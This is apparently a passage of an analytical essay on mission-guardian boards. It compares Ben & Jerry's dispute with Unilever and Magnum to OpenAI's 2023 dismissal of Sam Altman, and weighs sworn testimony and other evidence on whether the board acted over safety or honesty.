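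The board did win concessions. It sued Unilever in July 2022, and in the settlement that December Unilever agreed to pay $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups chosen by Mittal, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. Unilever also agreed to buy almonds from a Palestinian cooperative, and a 2023 amendment set these purchases at $2 million a year for at least ten years, or at least $20 million in total. Fried and Reiter describe the settlement as the use of "hold-up power to extract funds for favored recipients". A director who wanted to help Palestinians would have seen it as a partial success.

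Unilever then refused consent for the first two groups Mittal chose, and an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable. In November 2024 the board sued again, over blocked donations, missed almond payments and alleged censorship of its statements on Gaza. In June 2025 Unilever stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which had received about $5 million a year, saying the trustees were resisting an audit.

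By then Unilever was already separating from its ice cream brands, which it spun off in December 2025 as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Fried and Reiter write that this will permanently protect Unilever from the guardians. That is nearly right, but The Spokesman-Review's *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company* reports that Unilever kept a 19.9% stake, so it would still bear about a fifth of any damage to Magnum's value.

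Magnum quickly got rid of the old board. It introduced a retroactive nine-year term limit, which ruled out Mittal and two colleagues, and required directors to sign its code of conduct. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign, leaving only the parent company's two appointees. ConfectioneryNews' *Inside Magnum and Ben & Jerry’s legal battle* (2026) reports Magnum's position that it removed nobody and that the directors had become ineligible, some by serving too long and others, including Mittal, through misconduct or policy breaches. Mittal sued Unilever and Magnum for defamation.

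The directors also challenged the new rules in court. On 21 August 2026, Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims in their main lawsuit and part of an eighth, as Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reports. Castel held that the merger agreement gave the independent directors no right to sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. They could still contest the new eligibility rules and sue in their own names over missed payments.

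Days later, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace the foundation. Cohen told Wells-Spackman (2026, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*) that the company had added the directors improperly and that its owner was undermining the independence of the social mission. A spokesperson replied that the appointments followed the merger agreement.

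These events make it harder to say that the guardians answered to nobody. Fried and Reiter call them "fully insulated", meaning that investors had no lawful way to strip them of power, yet the owner emptied the board by changing its bylaws. Fried and Reiter respond in a footnote that the legality of the move was in dispute, and that for more than four years everyone, including Unilever, had acted as though the directors were untouchable. That is a fair answer about the damage done in those years, but the August ruling, which came after their paper, left the directors with less legal protection than "fully insulated" suggests.

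### OpenAI as the second case

Fried and Reiter find the same pattern at OpenAI, with some differences that they acknowledge.

| | Ben & Jerry's | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | Unilever and, through it, Unilever's shareholders | Microsoft and venture capital funds |
| Guardians | Nine of eleven directors, who chose their successors | All of the nonprofit's directors, who chose their successors |
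| Powers | Social mission, brand and charitable giving | Full control of the business |
| Origin | A deliberate bargain in 2000 | The company's start as a nonprofit |
| Decision | Ending the Israeli licence, 2021 | Dismissing Altman, 2023 |
| Harm to investors | Lawsuits, sales by state funds and some of the fall in the share price | Danger of losing nearly everything |
| Effect on the mission | Zinger gained permanent rights | Altman stayed, while three of the four directors who dismissed him and several safety-minded researchers left |

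OpenAI's directors had much more power, and they came closer to destroying what their investors owned. Fried and Reiter recount an exchange, reported in the New York Times, in which Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the board that its duty could not be to let the company die. One director replied that destroying the company "could be consistent with the board's mission". This was a defensible statement of the nonprofit's duties, and investors had signed papers that warned them of it, but Fried and Reiter think investors should fear this situation.

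The claim that the mission suffered is weaker for OpenAI than for Ben & Jerry's. Zinger ended up with stronger rights than before, while Altman only returned to the job he already had. The claim about OpenAI therefore depends on who left. Fried and Reiter name Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, who both later founded competing companies, as reportedly among the most safety-minded people at OpenAI. They say only that the crisis "may well have caused, or at least accelerated" the two departures, and that OpenAI "may well" be less safe as a result. Murati had also wanted Altman back and signed the staff's letter, so she is an awkward example of someone the board's defeat drove away.

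The nonprofit's mission was to benefit humanity, and OpenAI was only a means to that end. So a researcher who leaves OpenAI to build AI more carefully elsewhere hasn't necessarily set that mission back, though adding another competitor might make everyone hurry.

Fried and Reiter also admit that they can't be sure why the board acted. The directors may have dismissed Altman for reasons other than safety, and "perhaps they just did not like him". Fried and Reiter say double trouble followed whatever the motives were. But they define double trouble by the mission as the guardians saw it, so the motives matter. If the directors acted mainly because they couldn't trust what Altman told them, their aim was to have a chief executive they could supervise. They failed at that too, but the departure of safety researchers is weaker evidence of that failure.

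### Why did the guardians lose?

Fried and Reiter blame the directors' lack of accountability. The same events also fit an explanation like Thompson's, that the directors had too little bargaining power. In both cases the board failed to protect the mission because somebody outside it could undo its decision. Unilever could sell the Israeli business after Ben & Jerry's directors announced the end of a licence, and Microsoft could hire Altman and everyone else at OpenAI after the directors dismissed him.

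The two explanations call for opposite remedies. On Fried and Reiter's account, investors need a way to remove guardians, as they have at Anthropic, where a large enough majority of shareholders can end the trust. If the problem was instead that the guardians were too weak, they need more control over money, contracts and staff so that their decisions last. Investors would then have more to fear, but guardians might serve the mission better. Fried and Reiter concede that letting investors remove guardians makes it more likely that guardians will do too little.

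Their best reply would be that sensible guardians consider their own weakness before they act. A director who can lose a seat over a blunder has a reason to find out first what the staff and the largest investor will do. But the directors at both companies lost their seats, and the prospect evidently didn't deter them. A formal power of removal might have worked better because everyone could have seen it in advance.

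### Two cases and a counterfactual

Only two companies have ever had fully insulated guardians, and both suffered a public breakdown. That record is striking, but the sample is very small, and the failure rate looks less extreme when counted in years. Ben & Jerry's went 21 years without an open breakdown, and OpenAI went more than four after it took on investors in 2019. Two breakdowns in about 26 combined years of operation is still worrying for an investor who hopes to hold shares for a decade.

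The choice of cases is also open to question. Fried and Reiter include only companies whose missions people understood "from inception" to be sharply at odds with investors' interests. Yet they also write that in 2000 nobody would have imagined a civil war with Unilever over Israel, so the conflict that broke Ben & Jerry's was not one that anybody had seen in its mission at the start. Fried and Reiter rightly take this as a warning that later guardians may behave quite unlike the first ones, but the warning could apply to any self-perpetuating board, including some they leave out.

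OpenAI adds less to the evidence than it first appears to, because it had to fit its investors in underneath an existing charity. Fried told Gioino that there was "never a point in time" when people looked at the for-profit arm and judged its structure the best possible. So Ben & Jerry's is the only company that deliberately chose fully insulated guardians. Because OpenAI's board was largely improvised, it is weaker evidence about whether a carefully designed mission board could work. The agency problem is less affected, since directors face the same incentives however they got their seats.

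Fried and Reiter's boldest claim, made in one sentence, is that the two breakdowns probably would not have happened if the guardians had been "normal directors", appointed by and accountable to people with money at risk. This is almost certainly true of Ben & Jerry's, since a board chosen by Unilever would have renewed the licence or quietly dropped the matter. It is also likely true of OpenAI. Microsoft and Thrive Capital wanted Altman back within hours or days, and directors who answered to them would probably have kept him, or at least consulted them before acting.

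But a board can avoid this kind of breakdown by never defying its investors. Bebchuk and Tallarita's argument predicts that normal directors would do exactly that, even when defiance would be right. If Altman's conduct did endanger the mission, a board that left him alone would have spared investors a weekend of turmoil without removing the danger. Fried and Reiter don't claim to have shown whether normal directors would have served the mission better.

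They are more careful than many of the people who might cite them. They deny that guardians will always harm investors or defeat their own missions. In a footnote they say they do not know whether fully insulated guardians at OpenAI are good for society, but hope these ones will turn out "just right". They accept that AI could seriously threaten humanity and that governments have limited ability to regulate it, so they can see why people want guardians inside AI companies. Fried told Gioino about OpenAI's old board, "I'm not saying these people were bad people, or they did the wrong thing."

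Their advice is mainly for investors. They think buying into a company with guardians whom investors can't remove is a serious risk. They also predict that few companies will choose such an arrangement again, and warn regulators not to count on it. They argue that guardians at one or two companies would do society little good, even if their judgement were perfect, because competitors without guardians would rush to take up any profitable work those companies gave up.

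## The opposite lesson, that the company overrode its own safeguard

Fried and Reiter warn regulators not to count on mission guardians. Others had given regulators the same warning in November 2023, but because OpenAI's guardians had proved too weak. They argued that OpenAI had set up a safeguard, publicized it, and then overridden it the first time it got in the way. This is the self-regulation-failure reading of the crisis. The rival anti-mission-board reading is the case against boards like OpenAI's.

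### The promise that the board could fire Altman

At a Bloomberg conference in San Francisco in June 2023, Altman addressed whether the world should trust him. "You shouldn't," he said, in remarks collected in Fast Company's *Sam Altman*. He said that no one person should have that trust and that he held no special voting shares. "The board can fire me," he went on. "I think that's important."

Earlier that month, Altman had said he didn't want to list OpenAI's shares because, once the company had developed superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), it would probably make decisions that "public market investors would view very strangely" (Shin, 2023, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public now*). Without public shareholders to restrain him, the board was the main internal check on him.

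The board used its power to fire Altman in November. Within five days the staff, Microsoft and other investors had forced it to take him back, and most of them stood to lose money if he stayed away. Restraint matters most when it costs a lot of money, so a check that fails as soon as powerful people stand to lose by it provides little protection. Better legal drafting would not have helped, since the directors already had every formal power they needed.

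OpenAI's failure also counts against weaker arrangements, such as safety teams and voluntary pledges, which cannot overrule the chief executive. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, serious self-regulation needs some body with that power, and OpenAI's example suggests that even this may not be enough.

Within a week of Altman's return, Lostri, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2023) argued in *The Chaos at OpenAI is a Death Knell for AI Self-Regulation* that "there's simply no credible way for AI companies to commit to moving slowly", and that any restraint would have to come from government. They compared AI with cybersecurity, where the US government relied on voluntary frameworks for decades while companies shipped insecure software, until the Biden administration called for holding the manufacturers accountable.

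Lostri and her colleagues assumed that the directors had acted out of caution about AI, but Emmett Shear, the second interim chief executive, had already denied that the board removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. The argument still holds without that assumption, because directors who can't remove a chief executive they don't trust can hardly restrain him on safety or anything else. But it is weaker, because if Shear was right, OpenAI's staff didn't have to weigh their money against a danger the board had named that weekend, and some of them might have chosen differently if they had.

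Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who helped found effective altruism, told WIRED in *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* (2023), "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad." He added that if the board was powerless, it was probably good to expose this. A false safeguard can do harm by making a real one seem unnecessary. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's ethical AI team, was also glad in a way that the crisis had happened, and argued in *How to Build Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that companies can't police themselves.

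The directors did fire Altman and still had the legal right to keep him out, so the claim that they "couldn't fire him" needs qualifying. Altman said in January 2024 that "the board did have all of the power there". But if the directors had held out, he would probably have gone to Microsoft, where, as Lostri and colleagues noted, he would have faced fewer checks than before.

### The former directors and their successors

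Two of the directors who lost that fight drew a general lesson from it in *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board* (Toner and McCauley, 2024), published in The Economist on 26 May. They wrote that they had joined the board "cautiously optimistic" that OpenAI's approach could be a blueprint for others, but had since concluded that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They thought that if any company could have governed itself while developing advanced AI safely, it would have been OpenAI. They wanted governments to start building effective regulation at once.

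They also defended the dismissal. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI board member gives her reasons for Sam Altman's short-lived dismissal* (2024) quotes their claim that "long-standing patterns of behaviour" by Altman had undermined the board's oversight of key decisions and internal safety protocols. They said executives had told the board of "a toxic culture of lying", and they complained that OpenAI had not released the report by the law firm that investigated the events.

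As evidence that things had got worse since they left, they cited Altman's return to the board and the departure of senior safety staff. Jan Leike had just resigned as joint head of the team working on how to control highly capable AI. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that Leike said management had no intention of giving the team the resources it had promised, and that OpenAI then disbanded the team. This adds to the evidence from the November weekend, because here a safety commitment lapsed without a boardroom crisis or a botched announcement.

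Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had joined the board as part of the settlement, replied in The Economist four days later. They rejected the account of Altman and said that in six months of nearly daily contact they had found him "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues". They relied on the law firm WilmerHale's investigation, which had involved dozens of interviews and 30,000 documents. *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (Kachwala, 2024) reports them as saying the investigation had found that the old board's decision did not arise from concerns about, among other things, the pace of development. Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024) adds that they pointed to a new safety committee and to OpenAI's voluntary commitments to the White House. They agreed with their predecessors that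 AI needs effective regulation.

The reply is stronger on Altman than on self-governance. A committee led by directors and a set of voluntary commitments are both forms of self-governance, so they don't answer the claim that self-governance gives way under pressure. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of OpenAI, argued in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection* that even the defence of Altman was partly beside the point, because Taylor and Summers had rebutted a claim about immediate safety dangers, while the old board's stated complaint was about candour. Those directors have since testified under oath about their reasons.

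Toner and McCauley also had an interest in their conclusion. If no board could have withstood the pressure, they were not to blame for their defeat. Taylor and Summers may have been right about Altman, in which case the staff and investors corrected a mistake and OpenAI ended up with the right chief executive. But that would still have happened because people with money and skills overruled the directors, which is not the protection Altman had described in June.

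### How staff and partners pull a company towards profit

OpenAI's investors had no votes, its independent directors had no shares, and profits were capped, so citing "profit incentives" does not show how the pressure for profit affected the company. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, tries to explain how it did.

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined "amoral drift" for the tendency of listed companies to drop their social commitments. Suppose a company avoids polluting, and a bidder who plans to pollute and earn more offers its shareholders a high price. Many shareholders may dislike the plan, but each knows that a single small holding will hardly affect the outcome, so each feels little responsibility and takes the money. The directors, who want to stay in control, foresee this and start polluting first. The remedies that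 Hart and Zingales considered, such as special voting shares or an entrenched board like a charitable foundation's, all take power from ordinary shareholders.

OpenAI had already taken nearly all of that power away. The chapter argues that the company guarded against the wrong people. OpenAI gave large stakes in its future profits to its employees and to Microsoft, whom it could not do without. The chapter calls such people and companies "superstakeholders". An unhappy shareholder can usually only sell, sue or vote, but OpenAI's engineers could stop the research by leaving, and Microsoft supplied the computers. Altman told an interviewer that if Microsoft cut OpenAI off from its servers, the work would be effectively paralysed.

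Equity also changes how much risk an employee wants the company to take. Suppose an engineer has shares worth $3 million, and the company must choose between a plan that would leave its value unchanged and a bolder one with an even chance of tripling or halving it. The bolder plan makes the shares worth $5.25 million on average, so the engineer has a reason to prefer it. A colleague who earns only a salary gains nothing if the value triples and may lose the job if it halves, and so will prefer the first plan. Neither employee's calculation includes harm to the public. According to the chapter, skilled AI developers can also find new work so easily that even the fear of layoffs barely restrains them.

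In February 2024 Thrive Capital bought shares from OpenAI employees at an $80 billion valuation, up from $29 billion the year before. The chapter describes this as a rise of nearly 300%, but the two figures give about 176%. During the crisis, outside investors were backing out of buying employees' shares and considering whether to value the company's equity at zero.

According to the chapter, this is likely to happen again, at Anthropic as well as OpenAI. A young company that needs scarce engineers and enormous computing power can't pay for them in cash, and banks are reluctant to lend to it. So it pays with a share of future profits, which creates new superstakeholders each time.

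The chapter considers some solutions but finds problems with them. A company could grant employees more shares if it met safety targets, but somebody would have to measure safety, and a board that had drifted from its mission could manipulate the results. Such awards also usually pay out after about three years, while the worst dangers might take decades to appear. Alternatively, the company could pay employees in cash instead of equity, using money raised through bonds that it need not repay if it meets its social goals. Few investors would buy such bonds on the scale that AI requires.

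The theory fits what happened, though the chapter, in its own words, "can only speculate" about the events inside OpenAI. Altman explains the staff's motives in nearly the opposite way. He said that a mass resignation "would have torched everyone's equity", which for many employees was most of their wealth, and he took their willingness to threaten to resign as a sign of commitment to the mission (Pringle, 2024, *Sam Altman admits being pushed out of OpenAI was ‘wild’*).

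This isn't very convincing as it stands. An employee who threatens to resign loses nothing if the board gives in, and the shares were already in danger. Microsoft had also offered to match the pay of anyone who joined it. Somebody who cared only about money could therefore sensibly have signed the letter, as could somebody who admired Altman or was angry that the board would not explain itself. At least nine in ten employees signed, which leaves too few non-signers for a useful comparison.

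Altman fits the theory poorly, because he pushed the company towards products and partnerships without holding any direct equity in it. Robison (2023) reported Altman saying in June that he had "enough money" but still got "a lot of selfish benefit" from the job. Influence and an interesting life can encourage the same behaviour as shares, and changing how a company pays people would not remove those incentives.

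### Shareholders on the board or rules from outside

On both readings, the structure failed and the people with the money won. Chatham House's *The drama at OpenAI shows that AI governance remains in the hands* (2023) described the split almost immediately, with accelerationists scorning the board and their opponents calling for rapid regulation.

People persuaded by the amoral-drift argument expect that making directors answer to shareholders would bring the pressure for profit into the board's decisions. Those who read the crisis as a failure of self-regulation therefore want rules that a company's investors and staff can't set aside. "Governments are the only ones who can say no to investors," Nicolas Moës of the Future Society, a think tank in Brussels, told WIRED.

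At the time of the crisis, France, Germany and Italy had just proposed that makers of large general-purpose models regulate themselves through mandatory codes of conduct. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators on the AI Act, said the events at OpenAI showed why the law had to go further.

A person could accept both remedies, with shareholders choosing the directors and the law limiting what those directors may do. The failure of self-restraint doesn't by itself show that governments would do better. Companies also influence the rules that bind them. Strine (2025), a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's law school, stresses this danger in an article on AI and corporate governance. Lostri and colleagues explicitly leave open whether regulation is the right strategy overall. They claim only that if society decides to restrain AI, it can't rely on the companies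 to do it.

Toner and McCauley generalise from OpenAI to other companies by treating it as the most favourable case, and argue that if self-governance failed there, it will fail in less promising places. OpenAI's legal form does look favourable, but in other ways the company was close to the worst case. It depended on one partner for its computing power, and its employees were about to sell shares. A mission board might have held out at a company with several suppliers and staff paid only in salaries, although such a company would struggle to compete at the frontier.

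The case refutes the simple version of Altman's promise, because directors with full legal authority could not make his dismissal last. It is much weaker evidence for either remedy, because neither was in place that weekend. OpenAI had no shareholder-elected directors, and the United States then relied mostly on voluntary commitments from AI companies.

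## Whether the dismissal was about safety or effective altruism

Vinod Khosla blamed the dismissal on the directors' "religion". Lostri and her colleagues, who drew the opposite lesson, assumed that the directors had acted out of caution about AI. Both were guessing at the motive in the week or so after the dismissal. The argument against mission-driven boards depends more on that guess, because if the directors removed Altman for reasons that would trouble any board, the crisis is poor evidence that directors who believe in a mission are dangerous.

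Much more evidence has come out since then, some of it given under oath. Almost everyone who supplied it had something to gain from a particular version of events.

### What people said in 2023 and 2024

In their notice of 17 November 2023, the directors cited a lack of candour and did not mention safety. The omission proves little, since they gave no details and may have feared a lawsuit if they did. But they gave this reason before the staff revolted and before anyone had called them zealots, so they did not invent it afterwards to save their reputations.

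Emmett Shear denied within three days of the dismissal that safety was the cause, but he had not been at OpenAI when it happened. The directors had just hired him, and he needed to stop the staff from leaving. He said he had checked the board's reasoning before he took the job, and that it supported selling OpenAI's models. He also promised an investigation, which suggests that he knew little beyond what the directors had told him. He ruled out only a "specific disagreement on safety", and directors with a more general worry about safety could still have told him there was no such disagreement.

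That week the press also reported that researchers had warned the board about Q*, a project to improve AI's mathematical reasoning. The warning would have been a clear safety motive for the dismissal, but Toner and McCauley did not include it in the reasons they later listed under oath.

The law firm WilmerHale had far better access than Shear. A special committee of the new board hired it on 8 December 2023, and in March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of its findings, but not the report itself. WilmerHale concluded that a loss of trust between the directors and Altman led to the dismissal. It ruled out as causes any concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or business partners. It also found that the notice of 17 November accurately described the directors' decision and reasons. It concluded that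 the directors acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who oversaw the review, owed their seats to the deal that brought Altman back. OpenAI also had customers to reassure, and a finding that its products had frightened its own board would have been awkward. But a company standing by Altman gained nothing from endorsing a notice that accused him of a lack of candour, which makes that part of the summary easier to believe. (WilmerHale endorsed the notice as an account of what the directors thought. That is different from agreeing that Altman had misled them.)

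Taylor called the affair "simply a breakdown in trust between the board and Mr. Altman", according to OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). But trust and safety overlap. If a director had told the lawyers, "I can't rely on what he tells us about safety reviews," the lawyers could have classified that as a problem of trust or of safety. Without the report, outsiders can't tell which they would have chosen.

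Toner made a similar claim on a TED podcast in May 2024. She said that Altman had withheld information from the board, including about the release of ChatGPT, and had given it "inaccurate information about the small number of formal safety processes" at the company. If so, the directors could not judge whether those processes worked. She was not under oath, and she was defending a decision that had led to the loss of her board seat and made her notorious in Silicon Valley.

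### Sutskever's memo and the sworn testimony

Elon Musk, who owned a competing AI company, sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of betraying its charitable mission. Because of the lawsuit, the people involved in the dismissal had to answer questions under oath. Musk's lawyers wanted the jury to distrust Altman, and Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes how they used the words of Murati, Sutskever and Toner against Altman in cross-examination.

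*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, posted on the forum LessWrong, contains long extracts from Sutskever's deposition of 1 October 2025. He confirmed that he wrote a 52-page memo about Altman for the three independent directors before the dismissal. One of them, most likely D'Angelo, had asked him for supporting screenshots. The memo began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against each other. Sutskever thought the right response was to dismiss him. He sent the memo by a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak, and kept it from Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to end the discussions.

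This memo is probably the best single piece of evidence about motive. Sutskever wrote it before the vote, for the people deciding how to vote, and did not expect the public to see it, so he had no need to disguise a fear of AI as a complaint about lying.

It is weaker evidence that the complaints were true. Sutskever testified that most or all of the screenshots had come from Murati. He had not checked her stories with the other people in them, and said it hadn't occurred to him to. When asked about one of the stories, he said no facts he had learned since had changed his view, but he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

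Sutskever had also been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and had waited until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". He got that majority when Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd left the board in 2023. So one of the main advocates of the dismissal was OpenAI's chief scientist, who used material from its chief technology officer. Neither had known ties to effective altruism.

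Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz revealed more about these documents in April 2026, in a New Yorker investigation published after more than 100 interviews. Techzine's *OpenAI CEO under fire* reports that they described about seventy pages of Slack messages and personnel documents that Sutskever had compiled for the board. Sutskever had also sent the directors a separate memo about Greg Brockman, which may explain why this figure is higher than 52. The reporters also had notes by Dario Amodei, who had left OpenAI to found Anthropic and now competed with Altman. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes their description of the memos together as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". The main theme was again honesty, though some of the alleged deceptions concerned safety.

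Murati's recorded testimony at the trial in Oakland, California, that spring was unusual because she supported the complaints but not the dismissal. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports her concern that Altman would tell one person one thing and the next person the opposite. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been candid with her by the autumn of 2023, she paused for a long time and answered "not always", according to a reporter's post that Futurism reproduced. Yet she had wanted him to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. She had since founded her own AI company, which gave her a commercial reason to embarrass OpenAI, but she had nothing to gain by exaggerating the case for a dismissal she had opposed.

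Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* quotes Toner's video testimony, in which she explained the vote by citing Altman's honesty and candour, his resistance to oversight, his manipulation of board processes and concerns raised by two of his senior managers. She did not list a dangerous product or a dispute over the speed of research. She did say that she first learned of ChatGPT's release because an employee asked another director whether the board knew about it. Zilis, who was on the board at the time, also recalled "extreme concern" among the directors that the company had released ChatGPT without telling them. Zilis works for Musk and is the mother of four of his children, so she was not a neutral witness, but her account matches Toner's on this point.

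McCauley, also on video, grouped the board's worries under resistance to oversight, lies, and the concerns of senior leaders. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said, according to The Mendocino Voice's (2026) courtroom report. Of the directors, she came closest to connecting these worries with AI's dangers, describing growing doubts about whether the nonprofit's board was really overseeing the business at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher".

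Sutskever appeared in person on 11 May. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he considered Altman's conduct "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI. His stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion by then, and at his deposition he had thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. Both gave him reason to go easy on Altman. But he also had reasons to criticize Altman, because he ran a competing laboratory, Safe Superintelligence, and had his own part in the dismissal to justify.

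Altman denied the central charge. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* quotes him as saying "I was not trying to deceive the board" and attributing the conflict to "misunderstandings". Even if the jury had believed all of this, it would not change what the directors thought in 2023.

The trial judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, would not let one of Musk's expert witnesses discuss catastrophe or human extinction. "This is not a trial on the safety of AI," she said, according to Local News Matters' *Musk v. Altman*. Lawyers therefore had less opportunity to ask what the directors feared from AI than what they thought of Altman, which may partly explain why safety played a small part in the testimony.

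### The signs of a safety or effective altruist motive

In October 2023, Toner and her co-authors published a paper that compared Anthropic's approach to safety favourably with OpenAI's. The paper angered Altman. Toner said on the podcast that he then lied to other directors to get her off the board, and that by this time the directors were "already talking pretty seriously about whether we needed to fire him" (Fortune, 2024).

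The dispute over Helen Toner's safety paper is weak evidence that the dismissal was about safety, because Sutskever also disliked the paper and still voted with her to remove Altman a few weeks later. He testified that it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a sitting director to publish it, and that he had discussed her departure with Altman and at one point supported it. A shared opinion of Anthropic therefore does not explain why he and Toner voted together.

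The paper may have affected the timing of the dismissal more than the motive. The four directors who doubted Altman were just enough for a majority on the board of six. If he had replaced Toner with an ally, they would have had only three votes, too few to remove him.

The complaint about safety reviews is better evidence for a safety motive. One section of Sutskever's memo concerned the deployment safety board, which reviewed models before release, and GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced less than two weeks before the dismissal. Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about what Jason Kwon, another executive, thought about the review. Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer, went further at the trial, contending that Altman had released the model without a safety review and falsely told others it did not need one.

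Sutskever could not support this from his own knowledge. He testified that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review, and that he had only thought he knew Altman's position on it from second-hand accounts. He had never asked Kwon. The memo accused Altman of lying about a safety procedure, which a director could find alarming without believing that GPT-4 Turbo itself was dangerous.

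There is some evidence that Sutskever had broader fears. Fortune (2024), in an article on Murati's departure that September, reported that he had raised alarms about Altman's inattention to the risks of AI. He later named his own company Safe Superintelligence. He could have worried about AI and also thought Altman was a liar, and the memo is better evidence of which concern he pressed on the other directors.

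Toner and McCauley had ties to the effective altruism movement, but D'Angelo and Sutskever were not known to belong to it. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy asked about the connections at Sutskever's deposition. Holden Karnofsky, the former head of Toner's old employer, Open Philanthropy, is married to Daniela Amodei, who works at Anthropic with her brother Dario. OpenAI had an obvious interest in making the dismissal look like the work of people with ties to a rival. It is hard to argue that Sutskever was recruited to the movement's cause, because he had only "vague knowledge" of Toner's link with Open Philanthropy and had little contact with her before they discussed Altman's management in 2023.

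D'Angelo's reasons are less well documented. He probably asked for the screenshots, and he was the only one of the four to keep his seat. By March 2024 he was on a board that, in Taylor's words, had "unanimously concluded" that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders. That would be surprising if he had thought Altman's leadership might lead to a catastrophe. It is easier to understand if he thought a stronger board could manage Altman's conduct, though he may simply have accepted defeat.

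#### The talks with Anthropic

During the weekend after the dismissal, the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever testified that he did not know whether Toner had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached her. The directors held a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei, who were excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea, but he remembered the other directors as "a lot more supportive", especially Toner.

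Toner disputes Sutskever's account. In a post that Marketing AI Institute quotes, she wrote that she had not made the call happen and that he was wrong to recall the other directors as supporting a merger. They agree that the call took place.

The Anthropic proposal fits poorly with a plan by effective altruists to hand OpenAI to their friends, although it is the most suggestive episode in the affair. Such a plan should have existed before the dismissal, but Sutskever described a proposal that surfaced afterwards and collapsed over problems that a planner would have looked into first. The directors had just lost their chief executive and needed someone who could run an AI laboratory, and Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI and knew it well.

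A board elected by shareholders would have been reluctant to discuss giving control to a smaller competitor. These directors took the call, which suggests that they cared more about who would develop AI responsibly than about OpenAI's independence. Sutskever also identified Toner as the director who told executives that destroying OpenAI could fit its mission. Both episodes are better evidence of what the directors were willing to do after Altman had gone than of why they removed him.

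### Safety, honesty or neither

Saying that the dismissal "was about safety" may mean that the directors wanted to stop or slow something dangerous. If so, there should be a model they wanted to hold back or a launch they tried to block. Toner and McCauley named neither when they explained their votes to the jury, and WilmerHale ruled out this explanation. The directors' choice of Murati as the first interim chief executive also fits poorly with it, since she had been in charge of the technology OpenAI was selling.

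At the other extreme, safety may have had nothing to do with the dismissal. Much of Sutskever's memo could have been written about a dispute at a bank, and executives who feel that their boss has played them off against each other can want him replaced without being concerned about AI risk. This may be almost the full explanation for D'Angelo, and a large part of it for Sutskever.

The evidence best supports an account between these two. The directors removed Altman because they no longer believed what he told them, and at least Toner and McCauley found this intolerable partly because they were supposed to be overseeing a dangerous technology. The evidence for the concern about honesty is stronger because it appears in the notice of 17 November and in Sutskever's memo. The evidence for the link to safety comes mostly from what the directors said later, after they had had time to think about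 how their decision looked.

On this account, the charge that belief had replaced judgement is much weaker, because directors of ordinary companies also dismiss chief executives they believe to be dishonest. The directors' beliefs about AI may still have influenced their decision. WilmerHale found that Altman's conduct did not require his removal, and people who think that a mistake with AI could kill everyone may tolerate less dishonesty than others would. Another board with the same memo might have warned Altman and kept him.

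The vote count limits that argument. Altman and Brockman were never going to vote for the dismissal, so it needed the votes of all four other directors. Altman would have kept his job if two directors friendlier to him had held Toner's and McCauley's seats, and to that extent the presence of effective altruists did matter. But D'Angelo and Sutskever, who did not belong to the movement, also voted for the dismissal, and either could have blocked it. Thompson's argument about bargaining power and Fried and Reiter's about accountability are largely unaffected, because neither depends on what the directors believed about AI.

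Those who read the crisis as a failure of self-regulation also lose the most dramatic version of their argument, in which money overrode a warning about a dangerous machine. The board still lost confidence in the information it was getting from the chief executive and could not replace him. That is a serious failure, because directors who can't trust such information may not find out about a dangerous machine. But if the affair was only a personal falling-out, regulators can learn much less from it about whether AI companies would restrain themselves when safety was at stake.

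## Whether the structure or its handling was at fault

If the directors dismissed Altman mainly because they no longer trusted him, their reason was one any company's board might have. Other boards have acted on such reasons without nearly losing the company. Some corporate governance researchers therefore hold that the crisis is not evidence against mission boards or self-restraint. On this view, a small, inexperienced board had a defensible case for dismissing Altman but handled the dismissal badly.

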